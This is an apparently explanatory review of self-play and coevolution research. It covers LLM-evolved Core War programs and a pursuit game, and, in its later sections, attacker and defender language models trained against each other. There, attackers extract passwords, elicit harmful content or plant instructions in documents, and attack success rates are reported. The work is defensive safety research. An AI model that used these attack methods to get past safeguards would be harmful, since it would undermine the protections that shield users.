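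One instruction, DAT, stops any process that tries to run it. Some programs scatter DATs across memory, where they may hit the opponent's code. Others copy themselves to new places, or search for the opponent before they attack. A program can also split into many processes, and it survives until all of them have stopped.

Kumar and colleagues scored programs by survival. A battle between N programs is worth N points, spread evenly over its duration, and at each moment the surviving programs share the points equally. If one of two programs dies a quarter of the way through, it earns 0.25 points and the winner earns 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Each result is an average over 20 battles with different starting positions.

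### One new champion per round

A run begins with one program written by a person. In the first round, the goal is to find a program that scores as well as possible against it. In later rounds, each new program fights the champions of the last K rounds, all in the same memory at once. With K = 1, it faces only the previous champion.

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short Redcode manual, one existing program, and a request to change the program in ways that could improve its performance. The prompt includes neither the opponents' code nor the results of the battles. The model therefore supplies the mutations, and only selection adapts the programs to their opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, showing a model its opponents' code had greatly reduced its worst losses, so a more informative prompt might have helped here too. Kumar and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt simple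 to focus on the evolution.

Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as follows:

1. Choose a few features of behaviour and divide their possible values into cells.
2. Create some random solutions, measure their features and fitness, and keep the fittest one in each cell.
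3. Pick a stored solution at random and make a modified copy.
4. Measure the copy, and store it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy is fitter than the occupant.
5. Return to step 3.

If the features are a robot's height and weight and fitness is its speed, MAP-Elites searches for the fastest robot of every size. A slow, tall robot survives as long as no robot of similar size is faster, and its descendants may be fast. Competitive fitness sharing also protects unusual individuals, but it identifies them by which opponents they beat rather than by features chosen in advance.

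For Core War, the features were the number of processes a program starts and the amount of memory it uses. When Kumar and colleagues put all programs in a single cell, so that only the fittest survived, the search found worse programs, especially in later rounds. The best programs generally started many processes, which makes them hard to kill. Among programs with few processes, those that spread widely through memory did better.

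### Specialists that beat one opponent

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate single-round search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs defeated 89.1 per cent of the 294 and defeated or tied with 96.3 per cent, but on average a single evolved program defeated or tied with only 27.9 per cent.

The 96.3 per cent is the share of opponents that at least one of the evolved programs beat or tied with. It is useful to a player who knows the opponent in advance and can choose the right program, but not to one who has to enter a single program against every opponent. The gap between the two figures is due to overspecialisation, which arose even though the opponent never changed.

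The language model had little prior knowledge of the game. A program it wrote without search defeated 1.7 per cent of the human programs on average, and eight such programs together defeated 22.1 per cent. Most of the specialists' ability therefore came from the search rather than from programs the model had memorised.

### What a longer history changed

Kumar and colleagues then ran the method for many rounds from 96 different starting programs for each of several values of K. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written programs that it defeated or tied with in one-on-one battles. Average generality rose over the rounds at every K. One champion, a selected example rather than a typical result, defeated 80.1 per cent of the human programs and tied with another 4.4 per cent.

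The human programs took no part in selection, apart from the one that started each run, so the rise is evidence of global progress and not just of improvement against ancestors. Few of the experiments in earlier sections had such a test. The test was also demanding, because the evolved programs trained in battles among several programs, where opponents can kill each other, and then had to win one-on-one.

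It is less clear why generality rose when K was 1. One reason may be that every round's search started with all earlier champions in its MAP-Elites archive, whatever the value of K. K limited how many of them served as opponents, but not how many could serve as parents, so a run with K = 1 could still reuse useful code from much earlier rounds. Later champions also came after more rounds of search. A search of the same total length against one fixed opponent would show how much of the gain came from changing the opponents.

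Raising K, the number of ancestors used as opponents, from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77 per cent. Cycles can still occur at K = 10 because a new champion needs a high total score but does not have to beat every ancestor.

All of these runs freeze the older programs, so they separate the effect of history from that of simultaneous selection. Because the opponents are fixed within a round, a rising score means real improvement against them. Unlike the opponents in matching pennies or predators and prey, the older programs cannot adapt in response. The results support testing against past champions, but they do not show how well this works when both sides change at once. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve together as a next step.

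### Similar results from different code

Kumar and colleagues also compared champions by their scores against each of the 317 human programs. Over the rounds, the scores of champions from different runs grew more similar, and within a run the scores changed less and less from one champion to the next.

With K = 10, the slowdown within a run is partly a result of the method, because each new champion counts for less as opponents accumulate, as in a hall of fame. This does not explain why separate runs became more alike, which Kumar and colleagues had not expected. They compare it to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits, such as eyes.

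At least some of the similarity has simpler explanations. If all champions become better, their lists contain more high scores and look more alike, even if they win in different ways. All runs also used the same language model and the same two MAP-Elites features. The convergence was weak and did not appear in every run. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

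The code itself did not converge. Kumar and colleagues compared programs with a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists, and found that the variation between runs stayed about the same. This is a rough measure of how a program works, because embeddings can reflect comments and names as well as instructions. The embeddings are still informative, since a simple linear formula based on them explained 46 per cent of the variation in generality among programs it had not been fitted to.

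### Pursuit and evasion without an outside standard

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had already used language models to evolve programs for both sides of a game. In Car Tag, a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower evader that can turn at will. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to make the catch. GPT-4o wrote new programs for the two sides in turn, until each side had 250. Dharna and colleagues compared four methods:

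- Vanilla self-play keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve it in light of its latest result.
- Novelty search keeps every program that the model considers new, however badly it plays.
- Quality-diversity self-play also keeps new kinds of program, but a program that resembles a stored one replaces it only if it plays better. This is a version of MAP-Elites without predefined cells.
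- The open-loop control asks for a new program without telling the model how the old one did.

No large collection of human programs existed for this game. Dharna and colleagues therefore built a test population after the runs from a few human-designed programs and, from each experiment, the three best programs and 15 random ones. This is fairer than testing a method only on opponents from its own run. But the same language model wrote nearly all of the test programs, so they may share weaknesses that playing them against each other would not expose.

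In a tournament of champions, only quality-diversity self-play produced strong programs for both sides, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Even the open-loop control produced pursuers that beat two human-designed ones. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o already knew good methods from textbooks and public code. If so, Car Tag is a poor test of self-play, whereas more depends on the search in Core War because its language is unfamiliar to the model.

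In their second game, which was less familiar to the model, attacking programs had to extract a password from a language model protected by one of seven defences. The three methods with feedback found attackers that beat the first six, while the open-loop control failed completely against the fifth and sixth. No attacker beat the seventh, which combines four earlier defences. As in Core War, it was easier to find a specialist for each opponent than one program that could deal with several.

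Dharna and colleagues then evolved defences against 18 successful attackers. Within ten attempts, every method, including the open-loop control, found defences that stopped them all. This shows that known weaknesses were easy to fix, but the test included no attackers that had adapted to the new defences.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Other researchers train the language models themselves as opponents. One model, the attacker, writes text meant to make another, the defender, produce harmful content or follow instructions planted in a document it reads. The defender learns to resist while still doing legitimate tasks. Like AlphaStar's players, both models improve through reinforcement learning or a related method instead of breeding.

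*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender, and another judges the replies. Some of the requests are harmless, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. It soon scored almost perfectly in training but did worse than the self-play defender on most outside tests. In one collection of attacks, 12.2 per cent succeeded against it and 4.0 per cent against the self-play defender. In another, the figures were 51.4 and 27.2 per cent.

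When Liu and colleagues added ordinary training examples to preserve the quality of conversation, the advantage disappeared in the first collection and shrank to 13 points in the second. The difference was clearer in the attackers. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of attacks when the defender was fixed, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent in self-play.

*DARWIN* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of an opponent that responds. It trains a guard against an attacker with a growing pool of strategies, and the current guard's results influence how the pool develops. As the pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies, the success rate of attack families excluded from training fell from 54 to 26 per cent. The rate was 49 per cent with a fixed pool of 50 strategies, and 38 per cent when the pool grew without feedback from the guard. Adding new strategies thus lowered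 the rate by 11 points, and feedback lowered it by another 12.

OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker alongside several defenders and tested attackers from different stages of a run against defenders from earlier and later stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. Attackers trained without a learning defender did well mainly against the model they had trained on. Self-play against only one defender also often led to a narrow range of attacks, while several defenders with different weaknesses encouraged variety.

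Wallace and colleagues used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, but kept the attacker's most successful attacks, some sets of tasks and all coding tasks for testing. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, with a highest result of 89 per cent. It also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote in 2025, independently of the training, though they could not adapt their attacks to the new model.

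Attacks that adapt to the defence are a harder test. *CoDeL* (2026) tested a co-evolved defender on two sets of such attacks without further training. In the first set, 8.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9 per cent against the best rival defence. In the second, 12.4 per cent succeeded. The rivals were separate systems, not the same defender trained without co-evolution, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

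### Remembering old attacks

A defender can forget how to resist old attacks once the attacker stops using them. To prevent this, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept a pool of attacks that had beaten the model and replayed them during training. On one model, six outside attack methods succeeded 78 per cent of the time on average before training, 5.1 per cent after self-play without the pool and 2.0 per cent with it, so self-play accounted for most of the improvement. The method removes an attack from the pool after the defender handles it well in a single replay, so a lucky refusal can remove an attack that is still dangerous.

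Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, keep a count of successes s and failures f for every stored attack, and estimate its chance of success as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

A new attack starts with one success, which gives it an estimated success rate of 2/3. The estimate falls to 1/2 after one failed replay and 2/5 after two. The program deletes an attack only if the estimate is below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than two, so one refusal is not enough. It also shrinks the counts every round, because evidence about an earlier defender may no longer apply. The attacker gets a bonus for rarely used combinations of 12 types of harm and 10 styles of attack, which serves a similar purpose to the cells of MAP-Elites.

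Yu and colleagues use a lenient definition of forgetting, in which old attacks must succeed more often than they did when they first worked. If an attack works 60 per cent of the time, drops to 5 per cent and later recovers to 60, the defender has lost what it learned, but the measured forgetting is zero. Testing attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other in a grid, as in the master tournaments for robots, gives better evidence. Defenders kept improving against every attacker, and no attacker from an earlier round succeeded more than 1.88 per cent of the time.

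Yu and colleagues also compared their attacker with one from *MAGIC* (2026), a method that alternates between training an attacker and a separate defender, without these additions. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded.

| Attacker | Four unfamiliar defenders, average | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, 150 steps | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
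| MAGIC, 300 steps | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, 150 steps | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, 300 steps | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

DACE's attacker looks worse than an untrained model when judged only against its own defender, yet it succeeds twice as often against unfamiliar defenders. MAGIC's attacker scores similarly low against its own defender, but after 300 steps it really is weaker than the untrained model. Relative fitness alone could not distinguish the two. Because MAGIC has neither the bonus for variety nor the stored attacks, the comparison does not show how much each contributes to DACE's advantage.

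DACE's defender also looks weaker against outside attacks than against its own ancestors. On one of the models tested, the strongest of five unfamiliar attack programs succeeded 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 54.7 per cent against MAGIC's defender. Attacks spread over several messages, which were absent from training, still worked for 79.1 per cent of harmful requests when the attacker had ten tries at each, down from 94.9 per cent before training.
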